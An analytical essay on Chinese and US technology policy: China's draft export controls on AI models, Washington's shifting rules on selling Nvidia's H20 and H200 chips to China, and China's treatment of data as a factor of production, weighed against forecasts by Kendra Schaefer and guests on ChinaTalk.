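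The July reports also said officials had discussed stopping foreign factories from making Chinese-designed chips, but under the milder draft the ministry offers automatic licences for this too. Industry may have had some influence on this change. Yuyuan Tantian's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, from an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, says drafting began in the first half of 2026 and officials consulted leading companies. Two lawyers who took part told it the published text reflected many of the companies' concerns. If so, the talks reported in July were probably part of this consultation. Companies also won changes to the 2023 generative AI rules, but only after those were published in draft.

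Her prediction of delays has been only weakly tested. The MOFCOM announcement already requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, and will do so until a final list takes effect. The requirement applies to sales of the technology, licences for use abroad and changes that put a foreign owner in control, as Meta's purchase of Manus would have done. On 22 October, six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed their open-source releases and overseas licensing.

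Six days is quick, but registering is easier than getting a licence, and a state-linked account trying to calm fears of a ban had a strong incentive to choose cases that went smoothly. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) adds that people abroad were already using DeepSeek's models, so the approval did not open a new market. The rare-earth delays that worried Schaefer arose under a working licence system, and no such system exists yet for AI models.

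The list was still a proposal when China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) described it on 2 November, and the public could comment until 15 November. According to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, MOFCOM opened the catalogue's previous revision for comment on 2 January 2025, and CGTN (2025) reported the final version in mid-July. At the same pace, the AI list would be final around the end of April 2027. But the earlier revision added only one technology, so this one could well take longer.

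### Will the strongest models stay open?

Two weeks before the draft appeared, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, made the opposite forecast to Schaefer's. He wrote in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier* (2026) that China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable. The automatic licence for open-source releases is evidence against this forecast for now, because a government about to close its best models would be unlikely to promise near-immediate approval for publishing them.

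It counts only slightly against him. Before October there was no export licence designed for new open models. The draft would create one, and officials could later make it harder to get. Catherine Thorbecke similarly argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is making clear it can shut off the flow, though it is not doing so now. The two forecasts are also closer than they look, because under the lag that Schaefer imagined, the newest Chinese model would usually be available only online and the downloadable weights would belong to an older one.

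Companies may also close their models without an order from Beijing. The draft requires a company to have an export licence, even if an automatic one, to publish a restricted model's weights, but not to sell online access to the model. This gives companies a small incentive to keep models closed, though Baidu had kept ERNIE 5.0 closed before the draft existed.

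## US chip controls and data policy

The United States faces a similar question about how much of its best chip technology to sell to a rival. Schaefer discussed it in *Dueling AI Development Strategies*, a Trivium China Podcast episode from 31 July 2025, eight days after the White House published its AI Action Plan. She said the plan left her optimistic because it was about competing with China "instead of just sort of trying to tie China's shoes together". She liked most of its domestic agenda, though she thought the deregulation was dangerous. Her doubts were mainly about how the plan would treat other countries.

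### The reversal on chip sales

Schaefer said that before Donald Trump returned to office, Washington treated chip controls as a national security matter, would not negotiate over them in trade deals, and only ever tightened them. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 would have capped how many chips various countries could buy. Schaefer thought it was a bad plan because if Saudi Arabia, for example, could buy only 50,000 American chips but wanted 60,000, it would get the other 10,000 from Beijing. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, but had not formally done so as of early 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

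She described the new strategy as selling as many American chips as possible to as many countries as possible, including China, while holding back the best ones. Chinese AI companies would get enough computing power to compete at a lower level, and Chinese chipmakers would struggle to find customers. The first test was the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 US limits. The administration stopped its sale in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July.

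Polk suggested that chip companies might have persuaded the administration to make the change, or that China's controls on rare earths might have left it no choice. Schaefer thought the industry had probably played a very large role, but she doubted that Washington had traded chips for rare earths. MOFCOM had said the United States acted unilaterally, which implied that China never asked for the H20, though she had no idea whether MOFCOM's account was true. The CAC had also just summoned Nvidia over possible security problems with the chip. She suggested that Beijing might be happy with the progress of its own chipmakers and see the offer as a "poisoned apple".

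Schaefer's main criticism was that Washington had acted in the wrong order. For years Chinese officials had begged companies to replace Windows, Android and Oracle, with little success, because buying American products was easier than doing the research. After the US measures against Huawei and ZTE in 2018, the mood changed and research spending rose. Washington then kept tightening controls without telling China what it could do to have one lifted. She thought Chinese companies might have stayed dependent on US technology if Washington had withheld only the newest chips from the start. By 2025 they knew Washington could cut them off at any time, so new sales would not stop them looking for alternatives.

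Some people in Washington had told Schaefer that nobody can measure how far China would have got without the controls. She disagreed, saying they had not been in China in 2018 to feel the change. Her experience is good evidence that attitudes shifted, but it doesn't show how much the controls slowed Chinese chipmaking, which is what the people in Washington were talking about.

### Conflicting signals

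The plan that favoured selling chips also promised to close loopholes in the existing controls, especially on components for chipmaking machines, which Washington called enforcement. Schaefer pointed out that the Biden administration had also talked of closing loopholes, and that Beijing had seen each step as a major expansion of the controls. Whether Beijing would see the new measures the same way depended on which technologies Washington chose to target.

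The plan also proposed building location checks into advanced chips to catch smuggling. Schaefer saw the appeal, since the checks would spare officials from chasing every sale. But she called the idea a hard sell, because the United States had spent five years worrying about hidden back doors in Chinese telecoms equipment, cars and port cranes, and now wanted to put a tracking system in China's critical infrastructure.

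Biden had mostly offered incentives to allies whose companies make chips and chipmaking tools, such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The new plan threatened them with tariffs and the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to foreign goods made with American technology, even if they contain no American parts. Schaefer said the rule covers nearly everything. She thought the pressure would work up to a point, but that the joint controls could break down if Washington pushed too hard.

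China published its own plan three days after the American one. It called for the United Nations to govern AI and for help to poorer countries. Schaefer found China's plan disingenuous and expected other countries to back neither plan.

### The H20 debate on ChinaTalk

About two weeks later, Jordan Schneider discussed the H20 with Chris Miller, who wrote a book on the chip industry, and Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND. By then Trump, who called the chip obsolete, had agreed to let Nvidia sell it in return for 15% of the revenue.

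In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, Heim explains why it was not. The H20 does about a seventh as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100, so it is poor for training models. But running a trained model depends heavily on how fast the chip can read its memory, and the H20 could do this faster than the H100 or any Chinese chip. Memory speed mattered more in 2025 than in earlier years because newer models produce long chains of reasoning before they answer.

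Two arguments for selling Nvidia's chips to China match the strategy Schaefer described. The chips would take customers from Huawei, and Chinese developers would keep using CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. Heim also argued that chips improve so quickly that an H20 will hardly matter in five or six years, so selling it would do little harm if AI is not decisive before then.

His case against selling was mostly about quantity. Officials estimated that Huawei would make about 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while Nvidia might sell China a million H20s. He didn't think selling H20s would hold Huawei back much, because Chinese chipmaking improves with every new phone, whoever sells the AI chips, and companies only have to move off CUDA once, as Google and others already have. Schneider added that the Chinese military could use any data centre in the country, and mentioned a report that part of the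 military had already tried to buy H20s. Heim preferred renting China computing power from American cloud companies, which could later cut off a customer.

Schaefer and Heim agreed that by 2025 selling chips could no longer stop China's drive for self-sufficiency. Schaefer concluded that Washington had wasted a good strategy, while Heim thought selling had lost most of its benefit. Heim's argument is more useful for deciding what to do next, because he weighs the small remaining benefit against the computing power China would gain. Schaefer did not discuss how many chips China would get, how well the H20 ran models, or what the military might do with it. But she paid more attention than the ChinaTalk guests to how American threats had changed the behaviour of Chinese companies.

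They also differed on Beijing's warnings about the H20. Miller's possible reasons were nervous security services, a wish to steer companies towards Huawei, and pressure on Nvidia to lobby in Washington. Schneider suspected that Beijing was partly pretending, since Washington can more easily allow sales of a chip that China claims not to want, and he expected Alibaba to buy it anyway. Heim thought the fear of tracking rested on a misunderstanding, because the location checks were meant to make sure that chips sold to places such as Malaysia did not end up in China. That weakens Schaefer's comparison with port cranes, although Beijing would still have reason to worry if Nvidia built the feature into every chip of a given type.

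### From the H20 to the H200

In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, this time for 25% of the revenue. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security put this into effect in January with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials would now judge applications case by case instead of refusing them by default. An independent American laboratory has to test the chips, and the buyer has to screen anyone who uses them remotely. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the company ships to American customers. Heim had asked for this kind of limit, but this one is loose.

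Schaefer said that Trump regarded every existing control as something to trade. She expected strong opposition in Washington and left open whether it would hold him back, while Polk thought it probably would not. The H200 decision supports Schaefer's view of how Trump regards the controls and Polk's doubt that opposition would hold him back.

She was also largely right about Beijing. By January, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had said China was "rejecting" the chip (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible in July. The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, under Chinese import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company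 could buy up to about 100,000 under its US licence, but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that, as of November, Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in a quarter and then stopped shipping them without explaining why. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while some 600,000 sat in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports. Schneider was right that Chinese companies would still want American chips, but he underestimated how far the state would go to limit them. Beijing seems to be rationing the H200 rather than refusing it. Heim had said that in Beijing's place he would do much the same, selling every Huawei chip first and filling the gap with Nvidia's.

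The conflicting signals continued. In November 2025 Washington suspended for a year its extension of controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies (Bureau of Industry and Security, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2025). In May 2026 officials confirmed that Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad still need licences for advanced chips (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). Yet the bureau's head was pressing his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

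Washington last tightened its chip controls in mid-November 2026, when it restricted remote access to American chips in third countries. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned amid scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting chips to China. Data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies must now identify their users, and chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need further licences. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that companies with pending sales have 90 days to get these licences.

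Officials described the rule as a way to stop companies getting around "existing restrictions", the language Schaefer had warned about. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) also states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. In Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), Trump suggests that the commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and says he understands both sides. Trump met Xi in Shenzhen three days later, and they left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

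Her expectation about allies is harder to judge. Senators are still proposing bills to make the Netherlands and Japan match US controls, which suggests that the threats in the 2025 plan have not fully worked. There is no sign so far of the unravelling she feared.

### Data as a factor of production

On a Trivium China podcast episode about data in July 2026, Schaefer complained that Washington saw only a tiny part of China's data policy, which she had been studying for six years.

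A factor of production is an input that businesses need to create value, traditionally land, labour or capital. Chinese policy also counted technology, and in 2020 the State Council, China's cabinet, added data as a fifth. Schaefer said the state takes responsibility for making sure that companies can get each factor. It runs schools and writes employment law so that companies can find workers, for example, and adding data means it must also build a market for data.

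She explained what is missing by comparing the purchase of an acre of forest with the purchase of regularly updated data on shipping containers:

| Problem | With land | What China is trying for data |
|---|---|---|
| Finding it | Property websites | Data exchanges, mostly set up by local governments |
| Pricing it | Comparable sales and appraisals | Valuation guidance from a state-linked appraisal society |
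| Proving who has rights to it | Deeds and public records | A property registry for data, with a trial in Shenzhen |
| Borrowing against it | Banks can value and resell it | Pilot loans from state banks |

The loans are meant for startups whose only valuable asset is data. An exchange certifies the data's value, and the bank uses that valuation to set the interest rate. In Schaefer's 2024 example, a company in Chongqing borrowed 1.3 million yuan, which she admitted was not much. Most sellers on the exchanges are state-owned companies, which she took as a sign that private companies are not very interested. She also said it was an open question whether the state needed to intervene at all.

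It does help explain China's strict data security rules. Washington sees them as a way to keep data in China, but Schaefer said Beijing sees them as guardrails that show companies what they may not trade, so they can trade the rest with confidence. She thought the state had made the rules so strict that they were now working against this goal.

### What the United States might gain

Schaefer wanted Washington to have a strategy for growth from data, without copying China's. She said Britain, Japan, the European Union, Canada and Australia already have one. American policy had instead concentrated on keeping data away from China, with measures on TikTok, telecoms equipment, port cranes and cars. She explained that a president can issue a security order at once, but investments in data may take twenty years to produce returns. She said Trump's AI plan contained good ideas for pooling research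 data, but the funding had not followed.

She cited an OECD estimate that sharing public data could bring benefits worth 1.5% of GDP, or between 1% and 4% if private data were included. Her best example was Transport for London, which released live transit data. According to a Deloitte study she described, the release led to 600 apps and 500 jobs, and saved the city about £130 million.

The London case is a good argument for publishing more government data. It offers little support for exchanges or property registries, because London needed neither. Publishing the data didn't require weaker security either, since a government can publish bus times and still ban Chinese port cranes, so Schaefer's complaint is mostly about attention and money.

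The conflict with security is more serious for the data Schaefer most wanted companies to pool, such as health records and records of equipment failures across many factories, because data useful to AI researchers would also be useful to a thief. Her warning in the Georgetown interview about joining separate social credit records also applies here.

### Cheap Chinese models

In the same episode she argued that Washington's focus on security could also cut American companies off from cheap AI. Trivium uses language models to sort huge numbers of Chinese policy documents. American models cost it two to ten times as much as Chinese ones, and about twenty times as much in one test. That difference can decide whether a product is worth building. She quoted a technology executive who used Chinese models for some features: "I don't need God to write my emails". She saw little risk in using Chinese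 models for Trivium's work because the documents are public and contain no client data.

Companies can also run open models in their own data centres, which she said "you can't really do with U.S. models". That was an exaggeration, as she had named Meta's Llama as a major American open-weight model a year earlier. Her narrower point was that the United States lacked a wide choice of cheap models that were good enough.

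The White House denied rumours at the time that it would restrict Chinese open models. Schaefer thought a ban without good alternatives would be "stupid", because American companies would pay more while their foreign competitors used the cheap models, and small businesses and laboratories would lose tools they needed for experiments. A ban would also be hard to enforce. The Commerce Department can block transactions involving technology from foreign adversaries, but downloading a free file is an unusual kind of transaction. Officials could instead pressure cloud companies or Hugging Face, though someone would soon post the files elsewhere. She preferred incentives for a cheap American open model, and said she didn't care which country her models came from.

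The security case against Chinese products can hold even if not all of them are spying tools. On the ChinaTalk episode, Schneider cited reporting, apparently from US intelligence sources, that China's Ministry of State Security had used engineers from Alibaba and ByteDance to process stolen American security clearance forms. If that is accurate, private ownership does little to stop the state from getting a company's help. Miller added that the United States would lose political influence if it or other countries relied on Chinese models, even without any theft.

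Schaefer thought Chinese companies were right not to rely on a chip supplier that could cut them off. American companies that build on Chinese models have a milder version of the same problem. They can keep the weights they have downloaded, but Beijing could withhold future ones.

A company that runs an open model on its own servers need not send data to China, so the risk of data theft comes mainly from Chinese apps and online services. Censorship is a separate problem. The 2025 plan directed officials to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, and Schaefer said the results could justify restrictions. Early research suggested that a downloaded copy of DeepSeek was less censored than the online version, though its training data still included Party material. This hardly matters for sorting documents, but it would matter a great deal in a school or newsroom. Her example of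 low-stakes work is a good argument against a general ban, but not against keeping Chinese models out of government contracts and sensitive systems.
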